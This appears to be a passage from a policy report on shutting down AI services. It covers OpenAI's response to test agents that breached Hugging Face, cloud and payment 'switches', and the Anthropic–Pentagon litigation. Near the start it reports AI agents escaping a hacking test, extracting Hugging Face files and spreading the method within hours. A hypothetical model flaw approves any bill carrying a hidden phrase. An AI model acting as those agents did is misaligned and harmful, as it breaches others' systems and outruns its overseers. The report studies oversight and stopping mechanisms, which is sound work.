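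Once the two companies compared evidence, attribution was quick. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials, which it had already replaced. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Each company had held part of the evidence, but OpenAI did not discover the link until four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure.

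### Shortening the decision

OpenAI now aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring detects worrying behaviour. The teams on call then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false, and are supposed to pause the activity if they can't. The two limits add up to an hour, compared with the five and a half hours OpenAI took on 19 July.

The new default may matter more than the time limit. On 27 June the test continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule they would have had to establish that nothing was wrong to keep it running. They might still have done so, since a test of hacking skills is bound to produce suspicious activity, but any doubt would have been a reason to pause it.

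OpenAI is also building tools to halt all tests of a given type across the company, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert. It plans to decide in advance who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. The need for such tools suggests that carrying out a stop was harder than it should have been, even if it was not the main delay.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI used what it knew about the incident to improve the monitoring it later ran on the records. If the current system includes those improvements, this incident was an easier test than the next one will be.

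No independent body has assessed the response. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned remedies. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI asked the organisations to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period falls between the 27 June decision and the July shutdown. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

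METR and Redwood's findings indicate how fast a stop would need to be. After one agent found a way to extract files from Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it within hours. Hugging Face's reconstruction contains about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. At that pace, even if a person took only an hour to decide on a stop, the agents would take more than 160 further actions in the meantime.

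### Comparing the switches

The table compares the layers using cases with a reasonably clear record. Speed leaves out the time people spent noticing and arguing.

| Layer and case | Speed | Completeness | Precision | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer suspends a customer: Belo, 2026 | No evidence | All of the firm's staff lost Claude | Apparently a false positive | 15 hours |
| Developer withdraws models: US order, June 2026 | About 4 hours to reach AWS | Both models, for all customers | Americans lost access under an order about foreigners | Nearly three weeks for Fable 5 |
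| Developer stops a test: OpenAI, July 2026 | About 6 to 30 hours for a full block | A related model version ran until 29 July | No evidence | No evidence |
| Deploying organisation: US health department, 2026 | Same day | Claude still worked in one internal tool | Other approved AI tools stayed on | No evidence |
| Cloud provider closes an account: Parler, 2021 | About a day, by choice | The whole network went offline | All 15 million accounts lost service | Five weeks, with another host |
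| Cloud provider cuts selected services: Microsoft, 2025 | No evidence | The unit had already moved its recordings | Only some services, for one unit | No evidence |
| Registry suspends domains: booters, December 2022 | No evidence | 25 of 48 came back | No evidence | Median of 19 hours, against the wishes of the police |
| App stores remove an app: TikTok, 2025 | No evidence | Existing users kept the app | No evidence | 26 days |
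| Payment firms: WikiLeaks, 2010 | No evidence | 95 per cent of donations stopped, but the site stayed up | No evidence | More than two years to win a ruling |
| Government cuts the power to an AI system | No case | No case | No case | No case |

Most of the speed column is empty because companies seldom publish when they decided to stop something. The shortest measured time, about four hours, comes from a developer that faced criminal penalties if it delayed. A deploying firm could probably act faster, since pausing a scheduled job takes minutes, but none of these cases includes a measured time for one.

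The completeness figures are hard to compare because the booters were trying to come back, while the US health department's employees moved to other tools. Any shutdown looks less complete when someone is trying to get around it, so the table can't establish that a domain seizure is weaker than a staff instruction.

Restoration depends mostly on whose agreement the customer needs. Belo had to change one company's mind, whereas Parler had to find a new host.

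### A region goes down

An accident at AWS gives some idea of what it would involve to shut down an entire cloud region, which might seem the surest way to stop a workload whose exact location nobody knows. Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, a software fault in AWS's northern Virginia region cut off access to DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Engineers identified the source in 50 minutes, but the disruption lasted fourteen and a half hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

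Users reported more than 11 million problems at over 2,500 companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Amazon Cloud Outage Takes Down Many Online Services Around the World*. DW listed the AI search service Perplexity, the messaging app Signal and Amazon's own Alexa among the affected services. Some customers in regions outside Virginia could not sign in to manage their systems, and for almost three hours customers could not open a support case.

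Even so, rented machines that were already running stayed up, and customers mainly had trouble starting new ones. If the insurer's claims software had been running in Virginia that night and had not needed the failed database, it could have kept approving claims while people elsewhere could not use Signal.

One AWS service for processing queued work failed for several hours, then cleared its backlog by 6 a.m. If the insurer relied on that service, it would have sent the night's payments late, including any for forged invoices. To prevent those payments, officials would have had to empty the queue or have the payments company refuse them before service returned.

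Restarting the region was slow because so many systems tried to recover at once. The software that manages AWS's physical servers became so overloaded that it made no progress, and engineers had no established procedure for fixing it. AWS restored the last affected data warehouses at 4.05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the fault began.

In a deliberate shutdown, unlike this accident, AWS could also turn off the running machines, which would make the stop more complete within the region but also more damaging. A workload with a standby copy in Ohio or Ireland could still keep running.

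### A faulty agent

Suppose an update to the insurer's orchestration software misplaces a decimal point, so the agent approves €900 for a €90 vet's bill. A clerk notices at 10.20, and the next payment run is at 11.00.

The insurer is best placed to switch the system off here. Its staff know the software changed that morning, so they can quickly trace the fault to that change, and the people who must decide work in the same company. Pausing the hourly job stops the overpayments without affecting anyone else's service. The insurer can then restore the previous version and correct the claims in the queue.

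The developer would probably see nothing wrong, because its model gave the right amount and the insurer's software changed it afterwards. Withdrawing the model would not help, since the second model's answers would go through the same software. Closing the cloud account would stop the agent, but also everything else the insurer runs there. The payments company is the best backup. If the insurer can't stop its own software by 11.00, it can ask the payments company to refuse the agent's credentials.

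### A flaw in the model everywhere

Now suppose the first model is used by 100 insurers and approves any vet's bill containing a particular hidden phrase. Fraudsters share the phrase online. An insurer that discovers the trick can protect itself, but the other 99 keep paying the fraudulent bills.

If 100 insurers took 20 days on average to find the flaw, they would be exposed for 2,000 insurer-days in total. If the first insurer to notice it instead told the developer on day three, and the developer confirmed the flaw and withdrew the model everywhere on day five, the total would fall to about 500. The developer's switch is better here even though the insurer that found the flaw could have stopped its own agent two days sooner.

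Tracing the problem to the model will probably be the slow part. A few forged bills look like ordinary fraud to one insurer, so the developer may need reports from several customers to be sure that the model is at fault. The developer can decide faster by starting with a milder step than a shutdown, such as a filter that refuses bills containing the phrase. On a platform like Bedrock, it would need AWS's help with either step, and neither would reach a self-hosted copy.

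The insurers' fallbacks are useful in this case, as long as the second model doesn't have the same flaw.

### A hostile operator

Finally, suppose the insurer is a fraud that sells cheap pet policies and uses the agent to reject every claim with a plausible letter. The insurer will not stop on its own, and the fraud could go undetected for months.

The cloud provider is best placed to shut down this company's agent, as long as the company rents its machines. Closing the account stops the agent whichever model it uses. Each developer could withdraw its own model, but the company would look for another supplier or download an open-weight model.

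The provider would have to learn about the fraud from someone else. An insurance supervisor that has received many complaints could supply both the evidence and a legal order. The order should reach the provider before the fraudsters hear of it, since even the one day's notice Parler received would give them time to copy their software to another host. It should also require the provider to preserve the records, because investigators will need them to work out who is owed money.

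If the company runs the agent on its own server, police would need to find the machine and seize it. While they looked, card companies could limit the number of victims by blocking new premium payments. Officials would consider cutting the network connection or the power, the last steps on Colgan and colleagues' ladder, only in a far more dangerous case.

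## When the holders disagree

An AI service usually runs only while every party it depends on lets it run. The hypothetical insurer's claims agent needs rented machines, a model, working credentials and legal permission. It stops if it loses any of these, although its second model lets it keep running if it loses one developer. Any one of the parties can usually switch the agent off alone, so when they disagree, the service tends to go off before they argue about it.

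### The price of four switches

Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose four parties can each stop a service, and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of stopping it wrongly. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of a year without a wrongful stop is:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.922

The service therefore has a 7.8 per cent chance of at least one wrongful stop each year. Over ten years the chance rises to about 55 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if only one party could stop it.

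In return, a dangerous service is much less likely to keep running. If each party has a 70 per cent chance of acting in time, all four fail in 0.8 per cent of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 30 per cent for a single party.

But the 0.8 per cent figure assumes that the parties notice the danger independently. If they all wait for the same warning, and it comes in only 60 per cent of cases, the chance of a stop falls to 59.5 per cent. Extra switches could never raise it above 60 per cent, so a second source of warnings would help more than a fifth switch. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face had its own alarms and did not have to wait for OpenAI's.

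| Rule, using the invented numbers | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Chance that a dangerous service keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Only one party can stop it | 2% | 30% |
| Any of the four can stop it | 7.8% | 0.8% |
| Any of the four can stop it, but all rely on one warning | 7.8% | 40.5% |
| Two of the four must agree | 0.2% | 8.4% |

Requiring two parties to agree would nearly eliminate wrongful stops, but only if each party gave up its right to act alone. A cloud provider, for example, can close an account without asking anyone. Agreement also takes time, so the true chance of failing to stop a fast-moving agent would be higher than 8.4 per cent.

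### Contracts, injunctions and damages

The contract usually governs the first days of a dispute, because the supplier can act on it without going to court. A customer who wants the service back has to negotiate or ask a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something.

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the American federal test for a permanent injunction. The party seeking one must show that it has suffered irreparable harm, that money would not make up for it, that the balance of hardship favours an order, and that the order would not damage the public interest. Parler failed to get even a temporary order, and Nayara got its services back before any judge ruled.

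Courts elsewhere have ordered suppliers to co-operate, as in the Amsterdam Trade Bank and WikiLeaks cases, but those orders came weeks or years after the cut-off.

Damages are the remaining remedy. Suppose a cloud provider wrongly closes the insurer's account for five days. The insurer loses €2 million in profit, and it paid the provider €300,000 over the previous year. A contract like AWS's excludes lost profits and caps most other claims at a year's fees, so the insurer could recover none of the €2 million and at most €300,000 for anything else.

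Larger damages would make suppliers more careful about suspensions, but they might also make them hesitate when the danger was real.

### Forcing a supplier to continue

A government can also try to force a developer to supply its model. The Defense Production Act, an American law from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to prioritise national defence orders. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that he might use it to declare the company essential to national security. Anthropic would then have had to supply Claude without its contractual restrictions. He did not do so, and no court had to decide whether the Act can make a developer supply a model on terms it has refused.

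A government can compel a supplier most easily when the supplier only has to leave a system alone. The Pentagon already had copies of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off, so it needed no order to keep them running. But a new version depends on the work of Anthropic's engineers, and a judge would find it hard to tell whether a company working under protest had done its best.

### The dispute over Claude's military uses

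American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

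Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal warfare autonomously, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth objected to giving any supplier a veto over military operations. In January 2026 he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

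At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th.

At 3.47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

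The formal letters reached Anthropic on 4 March. A day or two later (accounts differ), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems within 180 days, and applied the ban to contractors' work for the department.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. It challenged the one under the older law, which covers military systems, in a federal district court in San Francisco. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, allows challenges only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

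On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic and blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the older law. Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to change suppliers by lawful means.

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. After the two rulings, companies could work with both Anthropic and the military but could not use Claude in Pentagon contracts for systems covered by the 2018 law, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding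 FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She thought the officials had not acted as if they really feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential days before he called it a threat. Emil Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic, although the department's rules assign such assessments to its intelligence under secretary.

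The government's description of the danger also changed. On 17 March Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. The government never rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it could not do either to a deployed model. Michael's next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were saying that real-time access was not the Pentagon's true concern.

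Lin sided with the government on a few points. She found, for example, that Anthropic had not proved that Trump exceeded his constitutional powers, and that the record did not show that the health department had made a final decision to drop Claude.

### The answer to "no kill switch"

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, so as to deny or disrupt its use.

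Katsas held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and these restrictions had more than once blocked requests from government users. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

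The majority also relied on an incident during a military operation abroad. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Press reports in the court record linked the incident to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

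Anthropic argued that it had no remote kill switch, but the court replied that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon would need new versions, and Anthropic would train them all. The majority also took seriously the possibility of an over-restricted model shutting down unexpectedly and making an operation fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

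The Pentagon would depend on any outside developer in the same way, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The majority could answer that Anthropic was different because it had refused a term the Pentagon considered essential. That reasoning would make a developer that openly states a limit easier to exclude than one that trains in a hidden limit, even though the hidden limit is more dangerous to a soldier.

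The 2018 law also requires the Secretary to find that no milder measure is reasonably available. One milder measure would have been to keep Claude for office work and use another model for weapons. The majority accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" because checking every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
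|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why officials acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of a hearing beforehand | A violation of Anthropic's rights | Justified by the need for speed, and harmless by the time of the ruling |
| Result | Designation under the older law set aside | Designation under the 2018 law upheld |

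Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" in the 2018 law covered only subversive and deceptive acts, because it follows terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On that reading, it would not cover a company that honestly enforces a published restriction. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

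The two decisions are compatible because the laws have different definitions. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. The Pentagon can therefore exclude Anthropic's Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude elsewhere.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have the same three judges or the full court reconsider its ruling. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, supported the request, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic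 Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

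The Pentagon's supporters emphasise what a commander needs. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of technology that a mission depends on. That is a strong reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a weaker one for labelling Anthropic a security risk, since the company had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

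The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably hear the case. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The government has separately appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides had agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

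### Opposite orders from two states

Both of Anthropic's cases involved a single government. Suppose the US government orders an American cloud provider to cut off a French hospital's AI service, and a court in Paris orders it to continue. Each state would apply its own law and punish disobedience through the staff, property and revenue it could reach. No court has authority over both states, so the provider would have to choose which penalty to accept.

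The Dutch judge in the Amsterdam Trade Bank case avoided such a conflict because he saw little sanctions risk for Microsoft. If the risk were real, an American provider would probably obey the US government, and the French hospital would lose its service.

Christakis supports a proposal for governments to settle such conflicts before they reach a company. The highest levels of the EU's proposed cloud law would avoid the conflict for a few public services, but a hospital outside those levels would still depend on its supplier's choice. A quick American licence, like the one Adobe obtained for Venezuela, would be cheaper if Washington were willing to grant it.

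### A cloud provider that refuses to switch off

In June 2026 AWS removed two Claude models from Bedrock when Anthropic asked. Suppose that next time AWS refuses, because thousands of customers are using the model and AWS doubts that a fault Anthropic has reported is real.

If Anthropic wanted a model switched off and the cloud provider refused, the contract between them would today decide who was right. On a platform such as Microsoft Foundry, where Anthropic runs the service, it could turn the model off itself. On Amazon Bedrock, it would have to enforce its contract with AWS, if necessary by asking a court for an injunction. Anthropic would argue that money could not repair the harm the model might do in the meantime, and AWS would reply that switching it off would harm its customers.

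While it waited, Anthropic could announce the fault so that customers could stop using the model themselves, and it could refuse to supply new versions. Officials could also order AWS to act if they had the legal power, which the AI Kill Switch Act would probably give them.

A contract could give developers the control that O'Brien and colleagues recommend by requiring the platform to withdraw a model within a few hours of a written safety request and raise any objections afterwards. But after Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf, a platform would reasonably worry that a developer might use such a clause against a competitor. The platform could insist on a technical explanation with each request, and on compensation if the explanation proved false.

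### When stopping is the dangerous choice

The suppliers' contracts mostly allow suspension because of the customer's behaviour or risks to the supplier. These grounds don't depend on how many people a suspension would hurt. A supplier could therefore have a contractual right to cut off a hospital whose staff were using the model to choose drug doses.

A judge would be more likely to consider the patients. The public interest counted against Parler but would probably favour a hospital. Courts can leave an unlawful decision in force if cancelling it would be worse. Lin cited a 2012 case in which a federal appeals court left an unlawful environmental decision in force because cancelling it could have caused regional blackouts. She saw no comparable danger in cancelling the Pentagon's designation. Another judge might use similar reasoning to postpone a shutdown that would disrupt a power grid.

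Even an urgent injunction takes hours, while a grid operator may need an answer in seconds. Most proposed reforms therefore try to prevent the emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would make officials consider moving essential operations to a backup. But its orders would stay in force during an appeal. That makes sense when an agent is spreading, but it could harm patients if officials had misjudged the danger. The compensation in the proposed British amendment might help a data centre's owner but not an injured patient.

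Another possibility is to exempt essential users through a list of approved customers, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. The staged return of Mythos 5 showed that a developer can work from such a list. But the exempt hospital would still be running a model that somebody considered dangerous, and anyone who stole its credentials could use the model too. The hospital also needs staff who can choose drug doses without the model, because an accident like AWS's in October 2025 could cut off access without warning.
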